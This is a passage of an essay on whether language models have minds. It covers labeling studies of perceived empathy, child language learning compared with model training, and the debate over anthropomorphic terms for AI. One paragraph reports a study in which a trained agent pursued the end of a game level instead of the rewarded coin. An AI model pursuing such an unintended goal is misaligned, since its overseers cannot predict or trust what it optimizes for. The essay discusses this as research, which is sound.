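Telling people that a machine wrote a text changes how they respond to it, which suggests that imagining a mind behind the text is not a pure reflex. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation they were in. Each person received a reply from either a human or a chatbot, with a label that was sometimes false. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when a reply was labeled as coming from an AI.

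*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin and colleagues, reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants rated replies from a language model as more empathic and supportive when they believed that a person had written them. Even people who had been told that a human was replying gave lower ratings if they suspected that the human had used AI.

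These experiments support one part of the critics' account and count against another. The words were the same under both labels, so some of what people got from them must have come from their beliefs about the source, as Reddy and Clark would predict. But changing the label changed those beliefs, so people don't imagine the same mind behind every fluent sentence.

Imagining a mind behind the text may still be partly a reflex. In a well-known optical illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after one has measured them. Reading may work similarly. The woman with the missed interview might know that no one is sorry for her and still find the reply comforting. This would explain why a label reduces people's sense of being heard without eliminating it. It also fits the suggestion in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information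 trust* that disclosure leaves a system's human-like cues in place but may change how users interpret them.

Users may instead be pretending. Mallory argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that we should understand our dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. A reader can follow a fictional detective's reasoning, learn facts about Victorian London and worry about the detective's health without believing that he exists. Weizenbaum instructed his users to pretend. If Mallory is right, thanking a chatbot is no more a mistake than crying at a film. This account is less reassuring when people have forgotten that they are pretending, or never knew that they were.

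### What the impression is worth

The critics' account of reading leads to what philosophers call a debunking argument. It undermines a belief by showing that we would hold it whether or not it were true. A short calculation shows how much this argument can achieve. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a mind, given the impression = odds of a mind beforehand × P(impression | mind) / P(impression | no mind).

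Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a chatbot has a mind. Suppose also that fluent text gives readers the impression of a mind 95 percent of the time when there is one and 90 percent of the time when there isn't. Getting that impression should then raise her estimate to about 10.5 percent. If fluent text gave the impression only 20 percent of the time when there was no mind behind it, her estimate should rise to about 35 percent.

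ELIZA and the Turing test results suggest that the true figures are closer to the first pair, at least for short conversations. Longer and less cooperative conversations might be better tests. Users who stepped out of the patient's role soon saw through ELIZA, and an impression of a mind that survives such testing is stronger evidence than an untested one.

However, the calculation never takes her estimate below 10 percent. If readers tend to imagine a mind behind any fluent text, their impression is a poor reason to think a mind is there, but it is no reason to think one isn't. We infer a mind behind a friend's letter in the same way, and the friend has one. Bender and Hanna write that readers imagine a mind "even though there is no mind there", but they need a separate argument to show that there is none. Bender and Koller offered an argument about meaning, but it concerned only systems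 trained on text alone, and it concluded that they don't understand language, not that they have no mind.

Downes objects that the octopus and the parrot beg the question. If human thinking takes place in a neural network, he argues, it too is essentially stochastic, so calling a model stochastic can't show that it lacks what we have. He is right about the word, but the octopus argument rests on what the training text leaves out and doesn't depend on how brains work. The claim that readers imagine a mind behind fluent text is also separate from the claim that models don't understand it. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* criticizes the parrot phrase at length but agrees that people humanize AI too readily.

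The debunking argument also applies only to evidence that depends on a reader's impression. Proof checkers accepted the proof about invariant subspaces, and the line of verse ended differently when researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit". Neither result depends on how the text strikes a reader. Such results may fall well short of showing a mind, but the psychology of reading gives no reason to discount them.

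In the labeling experiments, people felt less heard when they believed a machine had written the words, even though the words were the same. Someone who knows she is reading a chatbot's output and feels sure that nobody is behind it may likewise be responding to the label. Her impression is then no better evidence than another reader's impression of a mind.

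## Whether models learn language as children do

Some defenders of language models suggest that if children learn what words mean by hearing them, perhaps a model can learn it by reading them. Bender and Koller rejected this comparison in 2020, and Bender (2025), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, still calls it misleading because children learn language in "socially rich, socially situated interactions".

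### Who makes the comparison

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed simulating a child's mind and then educating it, instead of simulating an adult's. *Large Language Models, Parrots, and Children* (Kesting, 2025) quotes his guess that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* quotes the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, who calls a machine that "starts like a baby and learns like a child" the oldest dream in AI, though nobody has built one yet.

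Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, comes closer to saying that models learn language as children do. According to Research & Development World, he described a small language model he made in 1985 as "a theory of how people learn what words mean", and said that people understand language in much the same way as large language models. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he also compares teaching such systems to behave well with teaching a child, since in both cases one can reward good behavior and punish bad.

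Other versions of the comparison are looser. The University of Rochester's *How artificial general intelligence could learn like a human* describes training AI as "not unlike raising a child". In Freethink's *Breakthrough AI learns language with “human-like” efficiency*, Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, compared one of his models to a child only in that both improve with practice. OpenAI's Sam Altman posted in 2022 that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u", but that is about people in general, not how children learn. The plainest statement is in a student newspaper, The Mancunion, whose *AI learns its first words (and helps explain how humans acquire language)* reports on a model trained with video from a baby's head-mounted camera and concludes that it learns "just as Sam, the human baby does".

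Kesting calls such comparisons "fictitious models of learning" and points out that people also compare babies to machines. The psycholinguist Albert Costa, for example, told his readers to think of a baby as a powerful statistical computer. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna argue that "false equivalences" between brains and machines inspire awe, which helps companies raise money. They may be right about the companies, but this doesn't show that the comparison is wrong, and Turing made it without having anything to sell.

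The claim that a model learns like a child could mean that the two learn from the same material, learn in the same way, or end up knowing the same things. One of these can be true without the others. A woman who grew up in Lisbon and a man who studied Portuguese from textbooks may speak it equally well, although they learned from different material in different ways. So evidence that children need other people to learn a language doesn't by itself show that a machine needs them too.

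### What children get from other people

Bender and Koller deny that children learn a language just by hearing it. They cite a 1976 paper by Catherine Snow and colleagues for the observation that Dutch children who watched German television by themselves didn't learn German. Bender and Koller acknowledge that Snow and colleagues mention this only in passing, in a paper about how mothers talk to their children.

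Older children can learn a good deal of a language from media. In 2020, Vanessa De Wilde and colleagues reported on 780 Dutch-speaking children in Belgium, aged 10 to 12, who had never had English lessons. Many could use English at an elementary level, and those who played computer games, used social media or spoke English tended to do best. But these children already had a first language, and much of what helped them was interactive.

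A 2003 study of younger children by Patricia Kuhl and colleagues is much better evidence. American nine-month-olds came to a laboratory for twelve sessions over about four weeks. In each session, a Mandarin speaker read to them and played with them for about 25 minutes. Afterward, they were about as good as babies growing up in Taiwan at telling apart two Mandarin consonants that English doesn't distinguish. Babies who got the same material from the same speakers on video or audio recordings did no better than babies who had heard only English.

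*ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (Bender, 2023) uses this research to support the claim that interaction is key to learning a language. The research supports that claim about babies, but it is an odd result to use in an argument about meaning, because the difference between two consonants is a matter of form. The recordings contained that difference, and the babies failed to learn it, probably because a screen or loudspeaker didn't engage them as a person did. A neural network can learn from a recording without anyone engaging it. The study is therefore good evidence that babies and models learn in different ways, but it doesn't show that form lacks the information needed to learn meaning.

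Experiments by Dare Baldwin and colleagues bear more directly on meaning. In one, toddlers of 18 to 20 months heard a new word while they looked at a new toy. They learned the word as the toy's name if the speaker was sitting with them and looking at the toy too, but not if she was hidden behind a screen. In another, an adult looked into a bucket and named the toy inside it while the child was looking at a different toy. Toddlers of 18 or 19 months often checked where she was looking and took the word to be the name of her toy. A learner who connected each word with whatever was in view would have got this wrong.

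In what psychologists call joint attention, a child and an adult attend to the same thing, and each is aware that the other is doing so. Michael Tomasello and Michael Jeffrey Farrar (1986) filmed 24 children with their mothers at 15 and 21 months. The more a mother named things her child was already attending to during shared play, the larger the child's vocabulary tended to be at 21 months. Children whose mothers more often named something else to redirect their attention tended to have smaller vocabularies. Mothers may find it easier to follow the interests of a child who talks more, so Tomasello and Farrar also taught new words to ten 17-month-olds. These children learned a word better if they were already looking at the object when the adult named it.

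Rechele Brooks and Andrew Meltzoff (2005) found that even younger babies, at 10 and 11 months, were more likely to look where an adult had turned if the adult's eyes were open than if they were closed. Babies who made sounds while following the adult's gaze tended to understand more words seven or eight months later. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that children start to use other people's attention before most of them can talk.

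Children can learn words from a speaker who isn't in the same room. In a 2014 study by Sarah Roseberry and colleagues, children aged 24 to 30 months learned new verbs from a person on a live video call, who could respond to what they did, but not from a recording of a person talking to another child. This result makes it less likely that the babies in Kuhl's study failed to learn simply because they were watching a screen.

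Bender and Koller conclude that children don't learn meaning from form alone, and that we shouldn't expect machines to either. The studies strongly support the conclusion about children. Extending it to machines requires another argument, because a machine might learn from a trillion sentences what a toddler learns by noticing where her mother is looking.

### Learning without being spoken to

Children also learn words from conversations they overhear. In 2001, Nameera Akhtar and colleagues had adults use new names for objects in front of two-year-olds. The children learned the names about as well when they overheard two adults talking as when an adult spoke to them. Akhtar and Paige Floor later found that even 18-month-olds could learn words this way.

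These results show that a child can sometimes learn by watching other people engage in joint attention, without taking part herself. They don't show that she can learn from words alone, because the children could see both the adults and the objects. A toddler who overhears a conversation about a new toy is in a much better position than the octopus, which can't see what the conversations it overhears are about.

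In some communities, children rely much more on what they overhear. Marisa Casillas and colleagues recorded ten children under three in a Tseltal Mayan village in southern Mexico. On average, people spoke directly to each child for less than four minutes an hour. The children still started to say words, and to combine them, at about the usual ages. An argument that assumes children need constant one-to-one conversation therefore applies only to some families.

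But speech addressed to children still seems useful there. In a Yucatec Mayan village, Laura Shneidman and Susan Goldin-Meadow found that two-year-olds who heard a wider range of words from adults speaking directly to them had larger vocabularies nearly a year later. The range of words they overheard made no such difference. This is consistent with the Tseltal study, because children may reach the main milestones with very little direct speech and still learn more words if they hear more of it.

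### Words for things that blind people can't see

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a girl named Kelli who had been blind since soon after birth. When they asked blindfolded sighted three-year-olds to "look up", the children turned their faces toward the ceiling, but Kelli raised her hands. When they told her she could touch something but not look at it, she tapped it lightly, and when they said she could look at it, she felt it all over. She had worked out that looking is a way of finding out about things, and she used the word for exploring them with her hands.

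Adults who have been blind from birth know a lot about words for seeing. When Marina Bedny and colleagues asked a group of them to judge how similar the meanings of verbs such as "peek", "glance" and "stare" are, their judgments were much like those of sighted people. They must have learned these differences without sight.

In a 2019 study, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked 20 adults who were blind from birth, and two groups of sighted adults, to sort animals by appearance. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture, but much less about color. Sighted people found color the easiest of these features to put into words, so if blind people mostly learned what animals look like from descriptions such as "elephants are gray", color should have been the easiest for them to learn. Blind people seem instead to have inferred an animal's appearance from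 what kind of animal it is and where it lives. In a later study of color, blind and sighted people gave similar explanations of why things have the colors they do, even when the blind participants were less sure what color a thing was.

These results support Piantadosi and Hill's view that much of a word's meaning comes from its connections with other concepts. They are weaker evidence about a system that has only text, because Kelli could learn about things by touch, and the blind adults knew from experience what a feather or a fur coat feels like. They had also spent their lives talking with other people. Harnad would say they had many grounded words from which to learn the rest.

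Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, holds in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022) that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". In a 2021 blog post with the same title, he wrote about "modality chauvinism", his term for the assumption that a mind needs some particular sense. He cited Daniel Kish, who is blind, and Helen Keller, who was Deafblind, to argue that people can develop concepts without any one of the senses, even concepts about what they can't perceive, and that models might have concepts too.

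In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'*, Bender (2024) objects that Agüera y Arcas, by comparing language models to blind and Deafblind people, uses disabled people's lives as evidence for the humanity of AI. She argues that he can't show that a model is like a person with an inner life and relationships, so he ends up saying that blind and Deafblind people, because of their disability, are like something that is plainly not human. Bender sees the comparison as one of several ways in which talk about AI dehumanizes people.

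Agüera y Arcas presumably meant to raise people's opinion of models, not to demean anyone. But Bender is right that he chose a disability as the point of resemblance, and the comparison also misdescribes the people involved. Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old. In her autobiography, she describes learning what "water" meant when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, held one of her hands under a pump and spelled the word into the other. She learned the word through joint attention by touch, which has little in common with training on a trillion words of text.

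The inference is also faulty, because people may be able to form concepts without sight, or without hearing, yet need some contact with the world. Researchers can still use studies of blind people's vocabulary to find out how much people learn from conversation, without suggesting that the participants resemble a machine.

### How much language a child hears

Children in talkative homes hear perhaps 7 million words a year, and others may hear 2 million or fewer. By age 13, that comes to between 26 and 91 million words. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 17 trillion tokens before post-training. At three-quarters of a word per token, this is about 12.75 trillion words, or about 140,000 times as many as a child in a talkative home hears by that age.

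People sometimes give a much smaller ratio. *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, from the Canadian research institute Amii, puts the training text of large models at more than a trillion words, and says this is a thousand times as many as a typical 13-year-old has experienced. The child would then have heard at least a billion words, or about 211,000 a day, which would take more than 23 hours a day at 150 words a minute. The ratio for a trillion words should be at least 10,000.

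Comparing only word counts leaves out what children see. In 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, during which her eyes have sent her brain about 20 million bytes a second. The total is more than 10¹⁵ bytes, which he estimated was about 50 times as much data as the largest language models had trained on. But most of what the eyes send is nearly the same from one second to the next, and blind children learn to talk without any of it. Still, the calculation shows that a child can take in a lot of data even though she hears relatively few words.

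Developers also want a model to know far more than a child does, so the amount of text they use doesn't show how much a model needs to learn everyday English. Since 2023, an annual research competition called the BabyLM Challenge has tried to find out by having entrants train models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version. The standard collection includes transcripts of adults talking to children, film subtitles, children's books and articles from a simplified encyclopedia.

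Many of the tests are about grammar. Researchers compare sentences that differ in just one respect. After "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Comparing unrelated sentences can mislead, because common words raise the probability of any sentence, grammatical or not. In an example from *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which makes the ungrammatical string about 64 times as likely.

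In the first year, the best BabyLM entries did better on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams gave their models simple text first and harder text later, to imitate a child's education, but this mostly didn't help. In 2024, the organizers ran a track for models that learned from images as well as text, and none of the entries beat the organizers' baseline models. In 2025, they added a track in which a small model could learn from a larger one's feedback, and some entries did better than the best methods of earlier years.

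The results in the last track are less childlike than they may seem. The larger model that gave feedback had learned from vastly more language than a parent has heard, and its feedback could pass some of that on. Some earlier entrants had also trained their models on the same text hundreds of times. The 2025 rules allowed ten passes, which still gives a model a billion words of training, counting repeats.

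According to Kesting, the linguist Roni Katzir objected to Piantadosi's and Hill's claims, saying that models given as much text as children get, or even much more, fail to learn "fundamental, systematic aspects of language". The results of the BabyLM competition make this harder to accept as a general statement, because the small models get many basic patterns right. The results don't refute it, since a good average score can hide failures on the rarer constructions that interest Katzir. The competition has shown that a learner can get a lot of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but Bender and Koller never denied that a model could learn form.

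### A model trained on one child's experience

The Genetic Literacy Project's *Teaching AI to learn language like a human child* (2024) describes training a model on only the input that a single child receives as an ideal test of what we can learn about children from models. Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues published the results of an attempt at something close to this in 2024. Their data came from Sam, the baby in *The Mancunion*'s report, who lived in Australia and sometimes wore a head-mounted camera between the ages of six months and two years. The camera recorded 61 hours, or about 1 percent of the time he was awake.

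The researchers transcribed what people said to Sam and paired about 37,500 utterances with video frames from around the same time. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists similar for frames and utterances from the same moment and different for other pairs. If adults said "ball" more often when a ball was in view, the list for "ball" would gradually become similar to the lists for pictures of balls.

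The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures from Sam's video and checking which picture it matched most closely to the word. It chose correctly about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A widely used model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet scored about 67 percent on the same test. When the pictures were photographs of objects that Sam had never seen, on a plain white background, the first model's score fell to about 35 percent.

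The model in the experiment learned to match some words to things without built-in rules for learning words, such as a rule that a new word probably names a whole object. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* took this to suggest that some elements of language learning aren't innate. The result shows that a learner doesn't need such rules to match some words to things, but children may have them anyway.

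The experiment also doesn't show that the model learned "just as Sam" did. People typed out what the adults said, so the model never had to find the words in a stream of sound. It learned mostly nouns and couldn't ask for anything or notice where someone was looking. In Baldwin's experiment with the bucket, a model of this kind would connect the new word with the toy in front of the camera, while toddlers correctly connect it with the toy the adult is looking at.

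The video also shows some results of joint attention. Sam chose where to turn his head, and adults often talked about what he was looking at. Trueswell et al. (2016) describe a picture of a baby looking at a shoe under his walker while his mother speaks. Many people who see only this picture guess correctly that she is saying "shoe". The model was in a similar position, because Sam and his parents had already narrowed down what the words were about. Video from a camera on a shelf would probably have been much less useful.

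In 2025, Vong and Lake tested whether the earlier result was specific to Sam. They used automatic transcription to train models on over 500 hours of video from three children, including him. Models trained on each child's video learned to match words with objects, though the details differed from child to child. The main result therefore doesn't depend on one family, although the videos are small samples of what the children experienced.

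In a related study, Wentao Wang and colleagues trained a network on the transcripts of Sam's recordings alone. It learned to separate nouns from verbs, and to put words for animals in one group and words for clothing in another. Adding the video made it somewhat better at predicting words, especially nouns and verbs, but didn't fundamentally change how it represented the language. This fits Bender and Koller's view that a model can learn from text which words are similar, but not what they stand for.

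### How models and children learn

Babies do some of what a language model does. In 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds a two-minute stream of four invented words, such as "bidaku" and "golabu", in random order and without pauses. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one, so "da" always came after "bi". At the end of a word, any of the other three words could follow, so each possible next syllable had a probability of about a third. The babies could then distinguish the words from strings of syllables that crossed a word boundary. They had learned something like the bigram table for the sentences about dogs and cats.

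This supports the idea that people and models share one method of learning, but children also do much that models don't. Nautilus' *When Kids Talk to Machines* describes research finding that children as young as 18 months are selective about whom they learn from. As they get older, they notice that someone may know a lot about one subject and little about another. A model in pre-training gets the same kind of correction from every sentence, whoever wrote it. It may learn that some sources are more reliable than others, but only because this helps it predict what they write.

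Models also learn words in a different order from children. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen (2022) measured when several language models learned to predict each of more than 600 words that children typically learn early. How common a word was affected when the models learned it far more than when children did. Children tend to learn a word earlier if it names something they can see and touch, but this made no comparable difference to the models. Both children and models were slower to learn words that usually occur in long sentences.

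*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) reports a larger difference: models learn grammar before meaning, while children typically grasp concepts before they master grammar. The paper suggests that grammatical patterns may be easier to learn statistically. A toddler who says "more juice" has very little grammar, but she knows what juice is and is asking for more of it.

These differences are strong evidence that models and children learn differently. They are weaker evidence about what each ends up knowing, because two learners can acquire the same knowledge in different orders. A child who learns "juice" early and "of" late will eventually know both words.

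### What linguists can learn from models

If models learn so differently from children, they might seem to have nothing to teach anyone about human language. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* compares this view to an ichthyologist's lack of interest in submarines, which also move underwater. *Language Is More Than Text* (2023) makes a similar point with an analogy from evolution. A robin's wing and a blackbird's wing come from a common ancestor, while a bat's wing evolved separately for the same purpose. People designed language models, so on this account studying them to learn about human language is even less apt than studying bats to learn how birds fly.

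The language scientists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald disagree. Their article appeared with 25 commentaries, to which they responded in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). One commentator, Philip Resnik, asks readers to imagine aliens who learn to write by reading everything people have written. He sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours, and compares them to sharks and dolphins, which both find prey, sharks by sensing electric fields and dolphins by using echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that if dolphins were scientists, they would learn a lot from sharks whose brains they could easily examine. They would find out which parts of their own method are necessary for catching prey and which are just one way of doing it.

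Futrell and Mahowald accept that models may learn differently from children, but argue that models can still help explain how it is possible to learn a language at all. Many linguists had thought that the patterns in what people say were not enough to learn from, and that a learner also needed a detailed built-in grammar. If a system without such a grammar learns a rule from examples, then the grammar isn't needed to learn that rule from those examples.

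English questions provide a well-known test. "The boy who is smiling can sing" becomes "Can the boy who is smiling sing?" The word "can" moves to the front, although "is" comes earlier in the sentence. A learner who always moved the first auxiliary verb would produce "Is the boy who smiling can sing?" Children seldom seem to make this mistake, and some linguists have argued that they can't have learned to avoid it from examples, because they hear too few of the right kind. Futrell and Mahowald report that an early type of network trained to turn statements into questions learned the wrong rule. But in a 2025 study, networks trained on the same data with a different, more realistic objective learned the right one. So a learner may get the right rule because of how it learns, even if nobody built that rule in.

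Hinton draws a stronger conclusion from the success of language models. He told Yascha Mounk that he doesn't believe in universal grammar, the theory that all human languages share an innate structure. Futrell and Mahowald say, more cautiously, that the models' success is evidence against the idea that innate preferences must be strict rules specific to language, but not against innate preferences in general. A learner might instead start with mild preferences, such as one for connecting words that are close together, and some of these might be useful for many other tasks.

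Critics reply that a model could learn any language, including ones no human community would speak, and is therefore a poor guide to human language. Mahowald and Futrell, with Julie Kallini and others, trained models on altered versions of English with unnatural rules, such as random word order. Every altered version was harder for the models to learn than ordinary English. Futrell and Mahowald also point out that people can sometimes learn unnatural rules. In a 2003 experiment, participants learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian.

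Such results reveal less about children when the model was trained on far more words than a child hears. If a model needs a trillion words to learn a rule, a child who has heard 30 million might still need innate knowledge to learn it. A model that learns the rule from 30 million words is much better evidence that the child doesn't need innate knowledge, although she may have it anyway.

Nearly all of this evidence is about grammar. The BabyLM grammar tests don't measure whether a model can match words with things, and the model trained on Sam's experience had his video to learn from.

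## Whether to describe models in human terms

People say that a toddler learned the word "juice" at breakfast, and that a network learned it when its weights changed. Using the same verb makes the two processes sound more alike than they are. Critics object similarly to saying that a model understands, answers or hallucinates, and Bender has proposed replacements for many of these words.

### What the critics object to

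Objections to describing programs in human terms are older than language models. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott made fun of programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. He argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

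Researchers also give tests hopeful names, as *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) points out. Bender gives the example of SuperGLUE, a set of short language tasks that its designers described as a "rigorous test of language understanding". In 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, and the press then reported that it had outperformed humans in understanding natural language. The score was real, but nobody had shown that people need to understand language in general to get a high one.

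Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that human terms also hide the people responsible for a system. If someone writes that Air Canada's chatbot made up a fare policy, the chatbot sounds responsible. "Air Canada gave customers a false policy through its chatbot" describes the same event but makes it clear that the company acted. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* makes a similar point about saying a system "decided" something when a company configured, tested and deployed it.

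Bender and Inie treat verbs of communication as a separate problem. Saying that a chatbot "told" someone something, or "lied", implies that it can intend to communicate. Anyone who thinks models have no such intentions will consider these verbs inaccurate, while Cappelen and Dever would accept them as accurate. The choice of verb therefore depends partly on one's view of whether models can intend to communicate, and can't settle that question.

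Bender gives three objections to the word "hallucination" in an interview with education researchers (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025, in *Unsafe AI for Education*). A hallucination is a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. The word also makes light of a symptom of serious mental illness. And it suggests a system that is mostly right and occasionally makes mistakes. The first two objections are reasonable, but the third relies on the same error as her comparison of chatbots to a Magic 8 Ball.

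### The proposed rewordings

In the newsletter article *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) list replacements for human terms by category. They admit that some are clunky, but think a longer phrase may make people stop and consider what a system does.

| Category | Common wording | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
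| Thinking | speech recognition | automatic transcription |
| Thinking | chatbots are good at … | chatbots are good for … |
| Thinking | hallucination | undesirable output |
| Thinking | goal | success condition |
| Communication | answer | output |
| Communication | chatbot | conversation simulator |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Agency | AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

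Some of these are plain improvements. "Automatic transcription" describes what the software is for more clearly than "speech recognition" does. *AnthroScore* (2024), which presents a way to measure anthropomorphism in writing, similarly recommends "the model's performance is poor" over "the model struggles". The change loses no meaning, since nobody who writes "struggles" means that the model is making an effort.

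"Undesirable output" covers both a chatbot inventing a court case and a chatbot swearing at a customer, but a lawyer needs to know which it was. "False statement" or "invented citation" would be more exact and would still avoid suggesting that the model perceives things. Bender and Inie defend their phrase by saying that there is no fundamental difference on the system's side between desirable and undesirable outputs. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers found features that were active for names the model had information about, and others that led it to decline to answer. When they artificially activated the first kind for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model made up the claim that he plays chess. So at least some false answers have a distinctive internal cause.

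"Good at" and "good for" also mean different things. A model may be good at writing fraudulent emails, and a bank's security team will want to know that, whether or not anyone should use the model for that purpose. Replacing "good at" with "good for" therefore works for a buyer choosing a product, but not for someone assessing a risk.

"Success condition" is a poor substitute for "goal" because the two can differ. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the network ran past it to the end. The success condition was still reaching the coin, but the network's behavior was easier to predict by supposing that its goal was the end of the level. A researcher who gave up the word "goal" would need another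 word for what the network seemed to be pursuing.

Bender and Inie say they like the "suitably gross acronym" of "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which makes the term more a joke than a proposal for accurate language. The word "unverified" is also false of an agent whose work somebody checks.

Machine-learning researchers can defend "learns" by pointing to its technical definition, roughly that a program learns if its performance on a task improves with data. Language models plainly learn by that definition. *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* uses the word "glosslighting" for an abuse of this defense, in which people use a technically redefined term for its everyday associations and then retreat to the narrow definition when somebody objects. For example, a company might advertise a model that "learns about you" and later explain that it only meant stored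 text. The abuse is in the switch between meanings, so a writer who explains what "learns" means and sticks to it isn't misleading anyone.

### When human terms predict best

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that we can predict what a thing will do in three ways: from physics, from what it is designed to do, or by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Someone playing against a chess program uses the third way rather than calculating the voltages in its chips. She supposes that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are, so she expects it to take her queen if she leaves the queen undefended.

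The same shortcut works for many AI agents. Suppose a man asks one to book the cheapest train to Leeds before noon, then goes out, and the first website it tries is down. If we assume that the agent wants a cheap ticket and can tell that the site is down, we can predict that it will try another. The same prediction in terms of weights and tokens would be too long for anyone to use, and "the man used the agent" doesn't help us predict what it does after he leaves. Dennett, an interpretationist, held that a system whose behavior can be predicted this way really does have beliefs and desires, but people can use the shortcut without agreeing.

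Describing a chatbot in human terms also leads to some wrong predictions. If the woman who missed her interview thinks of the chatbot as a friend who is sorry for her, she might expect it to ask next week how things turned out. It won't if it keeps no record between conversations. Saying that it wants to help her write a letter still predicts well what it will do in the next few minutes.

In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), Shanahan sees no harm in saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park, because everyone knows this is shorthand. Language models converse so well that people can easily forget that such talk is shorthand, so he recommends that we keep reminding ourselves how the models actually work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, argues for describing specific capacities. A writer following this advice would say that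 a model can keep track of a plan over several hours, if it can, and leave open whether it cares how the plan turns out.

Mechanical descriptions can mislead too. Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* objects to saying that software "recognizes" a face. It prefers "crunching numbers", but concedes that this is also a metaphor. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) notes that metaphors are always partial. A plastics extruder doesn't solve problems or adapt its output to them, so someone who used "synthetic text extruding machine" to predict what language models can do would not have expected one to settle the invariant subspace problem.

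Underrating the systems does practical harm, which worries some critics of the AI industry. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer argue that treating AI as hype or a con is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is going on. Their concerns include job losses and officials revoking visas because an AI tool flagged someone's speech. A worker who has heard that chatbots only extrude text may be badly prepared for one that can do much of her job.

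### Whether the wording changes what people think

The critics' practical case assumes that human terms affect readers. Glessmer's (2026) blog post *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing “AI”* summarizes the risks that Inie, Zukerman and Bender listed in a paper that year. One is misplaced trust, and another is spillover, where a person sees that a chatbot writes well and concludes that it also gives good health advice. Bender helped run one of the first large tests of whether wording has such effects.

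For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented eight pairs of products, such as two recommender systems or two apps for diagnosing illness. They wrote two pitches of under 80 words for each product, one in human terms and one without them. Each of the 954 participants saw both products in every pair, with one chosen at random to be described in human terms and the other described without them. Most participants had to say which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use.

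Participants chose the product with the human wording 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times, a 51 percent share that chance could easily produce. When asked which product would give its users better output, they again chose the one with the human wording about 51 percent of the time. With nearly 5,000 choices, an overall preference of 55 percent would have been hard to miss.

There were exceptions. For recommender systems and personal assistants, participants chose the human wording about 56 percent of the time. For drones, 57 percent preferred the plain wording in the first study, but the second, which used a different kind of human term, found no difference. People aged 61 to 65 favored the human wording. But Inie and colleagues made so many comparisons that a few will look significant by chance, so these results need repeating. In optional comments, many participants said they distrusted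 both products and had picked the one that could do less damage.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave each of 815 American participants seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. For 718 of them, the excerpts explained either language models or recommendation systems, with or without human terms. In the version without them, "How they think and make the decisions they do" became "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

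Hou and colleagues analyzed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Bayes factors can distinguish evidence that the wording has no effect from a lack of evidence. With both technologies combined, the data favored no effect on twelve of thirteen measures and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the data favored no effect on seven measures, were inconclusive on five, and gave weak evidence of an effect on one.

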